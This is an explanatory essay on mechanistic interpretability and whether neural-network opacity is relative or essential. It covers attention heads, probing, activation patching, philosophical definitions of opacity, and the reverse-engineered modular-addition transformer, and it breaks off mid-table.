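# Reverse-engineered neural networks as evidence that their opacity is only relative

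## Neural networks and what reverse-engineering one involves

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Neural networks underlie most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers and engineers often call them opaque, but researchers have worked out almost completely how a few small ones operate, and have explained parts of some larger ones. These successes bear on whether the opacity is a gap in present knowledge, which better tools could close, or a permanent limit on human understanding. To judge that, a reader needs to know roughly what a network contains and what kind of experiment justifies a claim to understand it.

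The arithmetic runs on weights and activations. Weights are numbers, fixed after training, that give the strength of each connection inside the network, and a large model has billions of them. Activations are the temporary values that the network's units take on while it processes a particular input. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training procedure then feeds text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers design this procedure, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

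Nothing in a neural network is hidden from its developer, who can print every weight and record every activation. But the numbers come without labels, and a weight of 0.37 between two units means nothing to a reader who does not know what either unit stands for. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the task to recovering readable source code from the binary file of a complicated program. Their work also shows that a network can be readable and still be hard to understand. They rewrote the weights of a one-layer toy language model as tables relating one word to another, and judged that no mystery about the algorithm remained. Yet just one of those tables had about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind.

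*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a passage that breaks off mid-sentence: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A competent language model continues with "Sally". How does it arrive at that word?

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which process a text as a row of positions and pass it through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that published papers document this design for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gemini, that Anthropic's research implies Claude uses it too, and that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. This section describes the standard design, and particular commercial models may differ from it.

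A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A name like "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", without one. For the aunt passage, treating every word as one token is a harmless simplification. The model then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token.

Each position in the text then has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. The list starts as the embedding, plus a marker for the position in many models. Each layer reads from the list, computes something, and adds the result back. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that the components share. According to Elhage and colleagues, the list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens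 of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the stream for later layers to read, unless some component cancels it by adding its negative.

At the second "Aunt", then, the stream begins with little more than the fact that the word is "Aunt". The name has to arrive from somewhere else, and only attention heads can bring it, since they alone move information from one position to another. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. In the account of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, settles how much weight to give each, gathers information from them, and writes the result to the current stream. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

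$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ consist of weights, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*.

The formula has separate terms for which positions the head reads from and what it copies. The numbers $A_{ij}$ determine the positions, and the model computes them afresh for each text by comparing the contents of the stream at *i* and *j*. The product of $W_O$ and $W_V$ determines what the head copies, and it is the same for every text. In the aunt passage, a head at the second "Aunt" reads from "Sally" and copies that word's identity forward, in a form that raises the chance of "Sally" as the next token. The head reads from "Sally", rather than "visiting" or "sad", because "Sally" came straight after an earlier "Aunt". The stream at "Sally" must therefore already contain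 a record of the word before it. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a head in an earlier layer had put that record there.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the attention heads in each layer and works on each position separately. Each of its neurons multiplies the numbers in the stream by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function that lets large values through and mostly blocks negative ones. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the function's output. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so an account that covers only attention heads leaves out most of the model. Elhage and colleagues dropped MLP layers from the models they studied, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

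After the last layer adds its output to the stream, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If the model is right, "Sally" has the highest probability.

### Features, circuits and crowded neurons

Engineers build networks out of parts such as heads and neurons, but these may not be the best parts for explaining how a network works. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed other parts in *Zoom In*, a study of a network that classifies images. Their basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something a person can name, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel. Formally, a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, or in the simplest case a single neuron.

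A circuit is a set of network components and the connections through which they carry out a task. Olah and colleagues used features as the components and traced, for example, how a car detector uses detectors for wheels and windows. Researchers who study language models often use whole attention heads instead. The earlier head that records the preceding word, the later head that copies "Sally", and the link between them make up such a circuit.

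Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for activity inside the network and for the thing in the world that the activity stands for. Whether a model represents aunts at all is a different question from which pattern of activations represents them. Here "feature" always means the pattern.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network's features harder to find. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and their tests found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits hard to read. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time.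 Attention heads can be polysemantic too.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that every neuron helps represent several. This works as long as only a few features are active at once, because their overlapping patterns then seldom interfere. Much recent work therefore trains auxiliary networks, such as the transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*, to separate the overlapping features.

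### Probing and intervening

Suppose a researcher suspects that the stream at the second "Aunt" already carries the aunt's name by the middle layers. The easiest check is a probe, a small model trained to read a particular piece of information from the network's activations. She collects a few thousand passages about aunts with various names, records the activations at the second "Aunt" in each, and trains the probe to output the name. If the probe also succeeds on new passages, the activations there contain the name in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

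A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and that among so many numbers it can easily pick up an accidental correlation. They would use probes to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. Astral Codex Ten calls the linear probe, which tests for a single direction, "the dumbest possible technique" and complains that it teaches very little about how a model works, but concedes that it is still widely used in the field.

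To find out whether the model uses the name, the researcher has to intervene in the network. Williams and colleagues describe the reasoning behind all such experiments. The researcher changes something inside the network, observes how its behaviour changes, and infers from the difference what the altered part was doing.

Ablation is the bluntest way to do this. The researcher switches off the head that copies "Sally" and lets the model finish the sentence without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to switch off a component, including replacing its activations with zeros, an average, random values, or activations from another input. If the probability of "Sally" collapses, the head mattered to this completion. The collapse does not show what the head contributed, because removing a head that supplied the name could have the same effect as removing one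 that helped another head find it. The method itself may also cause the damage. Zeros may put the later layers into a state that no real text would produce, and the network may then make errors unrelated to the head's normal role. A negative result can also mislead, because some models have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. The model may therefore still produce "Sally" without the head that normally provides it.

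Activation patching is a more delicate method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during a run with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", and the same design works for the aunt example. The researcher runs the model on the original passage and saves the activations. She then runs it on a copy in which the aunt's name is Carol and checks that it answers "Carol". Finally, she runs the Carol passage again, replacing the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Sally passage. If the answer shifts towards "Sally", the activation there carries the information that distinguishes the two passages, and the rest of the network uses it. By repeating this at every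 layer and position, she can map the route the name takes through the network. The swap would probably work at the first mention of the name in the early layers, and at the final "Aunt" in later ones.

Patching cannot locate the causes of anything the two passages share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of prompts about the capitals of Italy and France, where patching can locate what makes the answer Rome rather than Paris, but not what makes it a city. Similarly, the experiment would miss components that lead the model to expect a name after "Aunt". *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the name may be encoded in several places at once, in which case the model can still produce the answer from the other copies when one is altered.

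In steering, the researcher strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in the activations and watches how the output changes. Adding a "Sally" direction in the middle of an unrelated sentence might well make the model write "Sally", which would show that the direction can affect the output. But it would be weak evidence about how the model arrives at "Sally" in the aunt passage, because a strong enough push near the last layer will raise the score of almost any name, however the model normally arrives at it.

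### The four steps

Each of these experiments settles something small. Reverse-engineering a network means recovering, from its weights and activations, the procedure by which it computes its outputs, and Ameisen and colleagues divide the work into four steps: decompose the network into components, describe the components, characterise how they interact, and validate the descriptions. (Sharkey and colleagues count three, because they treat interactions as part of the description.)

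For the aunt passage, a researcher could decompose the network into attention heads or into features, and there may be no single right choice. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think the best way to divide it depends on whether one wants to predict it, control it or catch it deceiving someone. The researcher then describes what each component does, for example that one head records the preceding word and another copies a word from earlier in the text. Researchers usually base their first descriptions on the inputs that activate a component most, and these descriptions are guesses. The claim about interaction is that the earlier head's record steers the later head's attention. A researcher can test this with path patching, a variant of patching that alters only what one component passes to another.

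To validate the whole account, the researcher tests whether it predicts anything new. If "Aunt Sally" is changed to "cousin Sally" in the first sentence, the later head should no longer single out "Sally", because "Aunt" no longer precedes it. If the head still does, the description is wrong. If the head behaves as predicted but the model still answers "Sally", some other route supplies the name and the account is incomplete. In either case, the researcher goes back to an earlier step.

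In practice, this has often been the weak step. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they cite several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Ameisen and colleagues call their own checks "very coarse". They typically altered several features at once, looked at whether the effects went in the expected direction, and worked at whichever layer gave the largest effect, although their account of the model implied much finer predictions.

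## Relative opacity, essential opacity and the argument from solved cases

If a researcher completes all four steps and recovers the procedure a network uses to compute its outputs, what her success shows about other networks depends on what opacity is. Philosophers who take up that question usually start from two definitions that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations.

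### Humphreys's two definitions

For Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, opacity always holds relative to some agent X. A process is epistemically opaque to X at a time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X exactly when X could not come to know them all, because this is "impossible, given the nature of X". Let $E$ be the set of relevant elements, let $K_{X,t}(e)$ mean that X knows element *e* at time *t*, and let $\Diamond_X$ mean "it is possible, given the nature of X, that". Then:

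$$\text{opaque to } X \text{ at } t: \quad \exists e \in E \;\; \neg K_{X,t}(e)$$

$$\text{essentially opaque to } X: \quad \neg \Diamond_X \, \exists t \;\, \forall e \in E \;\; K_{X,t}(e)$$

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys used a single term, "epistemically opaque", and only later separated its weaker and stronger senses. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the term applies when either a process runs too fast for people to follow in detail or no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. Trained networks seem to meet both conditions. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes the book's account of the opposite condition, transparency, as an ability to break a process into modular steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. This is close to what a reverse-engineer hopes to achieve.

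San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that anything essentially opaque is also opaque in the weaker sense. So people who call a network's opacity merely relative grant that it meets Humphreys's weaker definition today but deny that it meets the stronger one.

Under both definitions, a system is opaque to a particular knower, so the claim that networks are opaque is incomplete without one. A refrigerator, for example, is opaque to most of its owners but transparent to the engineers who designed it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, has in mind the agent responsible for a decision, such as an official who acts on a system's output. In a dispute about permanent limits, the relevant knower is the best-placed team of human researchers. Humphreys allows for teams when he doubts that any "group of humans" could follow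 a typical simulation.

The weaker definition must also specify a time because, as San Pedro observes, an agent's knowledge can improve until a process that was once opaque to her becomes fully transparent. Essential opacity rules this out at any time. Schliesser defines opacity as an inability to survey the steps in time for the decision. By that standard, an explanation that takes three months to produce leaves the network opaque to anyone who had to act on its output the same afternoon. Schliesser thinks reverse engineering after a failure is very difficult with language models and sometimes perhaps impossible. But when a reader suggested that no auditor could ever trace the models' outputs, he replied that he did not want to rule out future developments.

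The word "all" sets a demanding standard, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro therefore prefers to speak of degrees of opacity, with essential opacity as the level below which a given agent cannot reduce it. The position of "all" in the stronger definition also matters, because it may be possible to know each element but not all of them together. For example, anyone can read a single entry in the huge word table from Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but nobody can learn the whole table. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, discusses a related distinction, due to the philosopher John Zerilli, between models that a person can inspect piece by piece and those a person can take in all at once. Taking everything in at once is surely too strict a test of knowledge, since it would make most long mathematical proofs essentially opaque to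 the mathematicians who wrote them.

Commentators disagree about the remaining phrase, "impossible, given the nature of X". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes the impossibility to be practical. It depends on the agent's time, money and computing power, so better techniques can shrink the range of the impossible. San Pedro assumes that an agent's nature does not change. Humphreys gives some support to each reading, since his definition mentions the agent's nature while his argument about simulations is that people cannot "in practice" reproduce or understand them. If more resources can remove essential opacity, then it is only relative opacity that is hard to remove. The claim that human knowers face a permanent limit depends on San Pedro's reading and is much harder to establish.

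### An unread program, an endless sum and a cipher

If a payroll program's author has died and nobody else knows how it works, the program is opaque to everyone. But its opacity is only relative, because a competent programmer could understand it after a month of reading the code.

Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time. A person making one addition per second without rest would need about 32,000 years to follow it. If every intermediate total is a relevant element, the computation is essentially opaque to humans. Yet the program is a few lines long and easy to explain, and the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer without the additions. Whether the computation is essentially opaque therefore depends on whether understanding it requires following its steps or only knowing its rule.

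A language model with billions of weights performs billions of multiplications for every token, so by the every-step standard it is essentially opaque too, and no discovery in interpretability could change that. But the adding program is also essentially opaque by this standard, and nobody finds it mysterious. A sceptic who wants to make a claim specific to neural networks needs another standard of relevance.

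The encrypted program is the most awkward case. Suppose someone encrypts a program with a 128-bit key. Anyone can print the encrypted file in full, but a computer trying a trillion keys per second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. A person with the key can read the program at once. She has the same human nature as a person without it, so on San Pedro's reading the program is not essentially opaque to human beings, even though those without the key will never understand it. Greif would probably call it essentially opaque to people without the key, because he counts opacity as essential when an agent has no realistic means of getting past its constraints.

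Likewise, a long record of failure to decipher neural networks need not reflect any limit of the human mind. But the comparison also supports the sceptic. Whoever encrypted the program started from a readable version, whereas nobody wrote a readable version of a language model, so there may be nothing like source code to recover.

### Relevant to whom, and with what instruments

Humphreys says little about relevance except that it depends on the kind of process. He gives the example of a step in a proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to count. Zednik goes further. For him an element is something like a step between input and output, and it is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output itself. (He writes of elements that the agent already knows. Taken literally, this would make every process transparent, since nobody could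 be ignorant of a relevant element. He presumably means elements that would explain the output to an agent who knew them.)

Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. A teller who operates it needs to know what kinds of data go in and which number comes out. An engineer who maintains it needs to know about the variables that turn the data into that number. Those variables may be high-level representations, which many networks learn and which do not map neatly onto individual weights. Zednik thinks that knowing these representations usually explains more than knowing the weights.

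Whether a network is opaque therefore depends on which elements are relevant. If they are the weights, the network is already transparent to its developers. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accordingly grants that networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense but finds them largely unintelligible in meaning. If every multiplication is relevant, a large network is essentially opaque for the same reason as the trillion additions. The question is open only if the relevant elements are the facts someone needs to say what procedure the network follows, predict its outputs on new inputs, and predict what would happen if a component changed. The dispute is interesting under this last standard, and the solved cases have to meet it.

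Instruments complicate matters further. Humphreys remarks that humans cannot see atoms even in principle, but he also discusses scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose output other devices must process before anyone can perceive it. A researcher may use a computer to find the few hundred weights that matter among billions, and then study those weights until she understands what they do. She then knows the relevant elements, and the computer has enlarged what a human can know. Alternatively, the computer may check a hypothesis on a million inputs and report that it holds. This gives her good reason to believe the hypothesis, but much of the evidence has never been examined by a person. Humphreys had the second case in mind when he wrote that computational methods push humans away from the centre of science.

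Interpretability research uses instruments in both ways. Some of these instruments are trained networks, such as the transcoders that separate overlapping features, so a researcher may rely on one opaque system to explain another. Still, if the knower may use instruments to find things out, essential opacity is much harder to prove, because the proof must cover instruments that nobody has invented yet.

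### In the network or in the knower

Everyone who accepts Humphreys's definitions treats opacity as a relation between a process and a knower, but they can still disagree about whether it is due to the process or the knower. Greif places Humphreys and Zednik among those who emphasise the knower's abilities, interests and situation. Others emphasise features of the networks themselves.

Drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, Duede writes that it is not possible to know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the network develops the algorithm autonomously in training. According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys later took a similar view. He attributed "representational opacity" to deep networks because the machine constructs the details of its internal representations, and people often cannot translate them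 into their own terms. Ratti argues that scientists who use such networks do not lose control of their science, because they still control other important components of the work.

Duede's reason is weak, because nobody designed the heart either, and physiologists know how it pumps blood. Part of the trouble may be the definition of opacity. Duede restates Humphreys's definition so that a process counts as opaque only when knowing all the relevant factors is *impossible*, and Søgaard quotes the same sentence as Humphreys's own, although it does not appear in the 2009 article. This wording leaves out the weaker sense of opacity, so anyone who uses it to call a network opaque is calling it essentially opaque without offering an argument.

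Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives its outputs, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. To find the source of each kind of opacity, he takes a model that everyone regards as transparent, adds one typical property of deep networks, and asks whether the result is still transparent. Size makes a model inference-opaque, because no reader could follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions. Nonlinearity does not, since a decision tree that sorts red cylinders and blue boxes from red boxes and blue cylinders is nonlinear, and anyone can follow it. Continuous values and hidden variables without a fixed meaning do not make a model inference-opaque either. Søgaard found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and he offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there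 are none.

Size is a property of the network, but it matters in this argument only because human short-term memory is limited and Søgaard's definition restricts experts to inspection. Researchers needed experiments and mathematics, as well as inspection of the weights, to explain even the small network that learned modular addition. Søgaard does not regard size as a final barrier. He recommends approximating large networks with smaller ones, but warns that shorter approximations tend to be less faithful, just as a half-page summary of a long novel leaves out more than a full-page one. He also shows that much more reduction would be needed, since pruning 19 of every 20 weights from a network with a million of them still leaves 50,000.

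If Søgaard is right about size, we should expect to be able to explain small networks, so explaining one is weak evidence that a large one can be explained. This is a problem for optimists, though not the one sceptics usually raise.

He traces training-opacity to a different source. Networks learn from small batches of data in random order, and the order affects the result. He argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, partly because nobody records the order. A developer could record it, so at least that part of the opacity is relative.

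Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give a less easily cured diagnosis. By learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. They treat training as a complex dynamical system, like a population of predators and prey, and name three features that make it hard to understand:

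- Training is sensitive to its starting point. In one experiment that they cite, a network learned successfully with one method of drawing its initial weights and failed to converge with another, although the two methods differed in a single parameter.
- Training involves feedback. The update to each weight depends on all the current weights, and then changes them.
- Training is sensitive to data. An alteration to one training image, too slight for the eye to notice, caused a network to change its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

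Because removing these features would change how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They add that learning opacity comes from the structure of the process, not from any lack of access or cognitive limitation. Their own evidence makes it doubtful that cognitive limitation can be ruled out. Much of it concerns what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the broad course of training without exact calculation. Needing exact calculation to do this looks very much like a cognitive limitation.

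How a network got its weights is a separate matter from what the finished weights do. Søgaard argues for this by imagining two identical networks. Training turns a random set of weights into network A. With a tiny but nonzero probability, the random draw that starts training could have produced exactly the same weights at once, as network B. A has a much longer history than B, but they compute everything in the same way, so A cannot be harder to explain as a mechanism. Learning opacity could therefore be irreducible even if the trained network were completely understood. Stein and Raidl also think coarser descriptions might help explain learning itself, just as ecologists can write useful equations for the sizes of predator and prey populations but not for each predator's hunts.

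### Proofs that finding circuits is hard

Computer scientists have a more exact notion of impossibility. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the task of finding a circuit in a multilayer perceptron are intractable. Roughly, if some widely believed conjectures are true, any algorithm that solves every instance of these tasks has a running time that grows impractically fast with the size of the network. Accepting approximate answers often does not help, although some more modest versions of the task are tractable.

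A model with only 144 attention heads has $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to test them all to find the smallest set that performs a task. A method must therefore take shortcuts, and the proofs imply that no shortcut is both fast and reliable on every network.

The proofs do not imply that any particular network is beyond explanation. As Humphreys notes, measures of computational complexity describe how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, not how long a real machine takes. A single network has a fixed size, so it has no growth rate. A task also counts as hard even if only some of its instances are hard, and those may be unusual networks that training never produces. Engineers routinely solve very large scheduling and circuit-design problems of types that are intractable in the worst case, because the instances that arise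 in practice have structure that an algorithm can exploit. The proofs do not rule out that trained networks have such structure too.

The worst-case results apply to machines as well as people, since they rule out every efficient algorithm, so they don't show a limit specific to human nature. In practice, they mean that a search technique that found the right circuit in one network isn't guaranteed to find it in the next, and researchers have to check its answer each time.

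### The argument in five premises

Optimists about interpretability often move quickly from the solved cases to the conclusion that all of this opacity is a temporary gap in knowledge. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers have explained some networks that nobody could previously explain, and have done so in all relevant elements.
2. Those explanations are correct, and not merely one of several that fit the evidence.
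3. The methods and mechanisms carry over from the solved cases to large models.
4. The solved cases are a fair sample of what networks contain.
5. Understood parts add up to an understood system.

The intended conclusion is that the opacity of frontier systems is relative. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the way people deploy it.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to refute the claim that every trained network is essentially opaque to human beings, because one counterexample defeats a universal claim. If some researchers know all the relevant elements of one trained network, human nature does not prevent people from knowing them, since whatever is actual is possible. Premise 2 is necessary because nobody can *know* a false explanation, however well it fits the outputs. The size of the network, why researchers chose it and how many other networks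 have been solved are irrelevant to this step.

A single solved network undermines any argument for essential opacity that rests on features it shares with other networks. If a solved network acquired its algorithm in training, then Duede's reason for thinking such algorithms unknowable is wrong for large networks as well as small ones. The same applies to arguments from nonlinearity and from hidden units to which nobody assigned a meaning. Size and complexity remain as reasons, because a small solved network has less of both.

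The sceptic can therefore retreat to a narrower claim, for example that every network above a certain size is essentially opaque. Premises 1 and 2 count against that claim only if one of the solved networks is above that size. The optimist needs all five premises to reach a conclusion about frontier systems. Premise 3 fails if the methods work only on networks small enough for exhaustive testing, and the solved cases would then not show that larger networks can be explained. Premise 4 fails if the methods do work inside large models but researchers have published only the mechanisms that happened to be simple, because the success rate among published cases would then be a poor guide to the rest. And even if researchers could explain any part they chose, they might be unable to say what the parts do together. The word order in Humphreys's stronger definition matters here, because essential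 opacity requires only that knowing *all* the elements is impossible, even if each one can be known. The optimist needs premise 5 to get from "each" to "all", and it must also cover whatever besides the weights determines how a deployed system behaves.

The first two premises deductively refute the universal claim. The rest of the argument extrapolates from the solved cases, so its strength depends on how large, varied and well tested they are. Intermediate conclusions need less support. Someone who claims only that one mechanism inside a large model is not essentially opaque needs a complete and correct explanation of that mechanism, but does not need to consider how the solved cases were sampled or whether the rest of the model can be explained.

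If one of the last three premises is false, the optimist's argument fails, but that does not show that the sceptic is right. The fact that nobody has yet explained frontier systems does not show that they are essentially opaque, just as it did not for the unread payroll program or the encrypted one. Humphreys concedes something similar about simulations. His critics Frigg and Reiss had imagined that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate. He replied that the opacity between the model and its application would then disappear, although he had called most processes in computational science essentially opaque. His concession is limited, because an exact solution replaces the long computation with a shorter one and leaves the original steps as unsurveyable as before. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they study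 a readable substitute for a network, because they can understand the substitute without understanding the original.

If capable people with good tools tried for decades to explain large networks and made no progress, a permanent limit would become more credible. To prove such a limit, a sceptic would have to show that every accurate account of a network's procedure, however the network is divided into parts, is too long or intricate for people to learn with any instrument. That would be hard to show, since no general method can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Søgaard's argument from size does not prove it, because a very large object can have a short description.

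## Complete understanding of one network: modular addition

Premise 1 requires that somebody fully know the relevant elements of at least one trained network. The best candidate is a small transformer that does clock arithmetic. Nanda and Lieberum explained online how it works in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), and Nanda, Chan and colleagues set out the evidence at length in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The published abstract of the 2023 paper says the result demonstrates that "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks", which is almost the wording of premise 1.

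### The task and the network

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. Given two numbers, *a* and *b*, and an equals sign, the network has to output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network has to learn the structure of the addition table from the entries it sees, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare to solving a Sudoku.

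The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its matrices contain about 227,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the training error.

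The network soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on the test questions, apparently because it had memorised its part of the table. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training questions, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this pattern, named it grokking. In their most extreme example, a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97 answered its training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on the test questions. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw that the numbers formed a ring.

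### Adding by rotation

The ring was a clue to the algorithm. Suppose each number *a* sits on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number *k* is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14 each number is 14/113 of the circle past the previous one, so they go round 14 times. At any frequency, adding *b* means turning through a further angle $wb$. A full turn leads back to the same position, so *a* + *b* falls at the same point as its remainder after division by 113.

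According to Nanda and colleagues, the network carries out this addition as follows:

1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into the coordinates of their points on the circle, $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$, at a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

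$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute a score that is highest when *c* is correct:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. The network adds up the scores from its different frequencies, and the total is the logit for *c*.

A smaller clock makes it possible to check this by hand. Take modulus 7, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so that the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each number is worth a seventh of a turn. The point for 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The identities in step 2 combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is exactly where the number 1 sits. Step 3 then compares this point with the point for each possible answer:

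| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, score close to it, at 0.62. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5.

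With 113 numbers on the circle, wrong answers can score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 at these two frequencies, but only −0.65 at frequency 52. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Unlike in the table, the wrong answers don't all get the same total, but the right answer still scores well above them.

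### Checking the algorithm against the network

A network that always adds correctly could be using any one of many methods, so evidence of which one it uses has to come from inside the network.

Lieberum noticed that the activations in an early version of the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, shows that the embedding had appreciable weight at only six of the 56 frequencies and that the later parts of the network made significant use of five. One attention head's weighting of the two numbers followed a wave of frequency 35, and one MLP neuron followed a wave of frequency 42. Nanda and colleagues rightly regard this periodicity as only suggestive, because a network could represent numbers as waves and still combine them in some other way.

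The weights provide a stricter test. If the network uses this algorithm, the matrix from the MLP's neurons to the logits should contain just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Ten such patterns reproduced the matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size. The matrix should also extract the coordinates of the sum from the neurons' activity. Along each of the ten corresponding directions, a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in that activity. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in step 4, explained 95% of the logits' variance over all questions and answers.

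Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Two of the attention heads also computed such products, and the other two seemed mainly to amplify the embedding.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The intact network had a loss of about 0.00000024, so it typically assigned the right answer a probability within a few ten-millionths of 1. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

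| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
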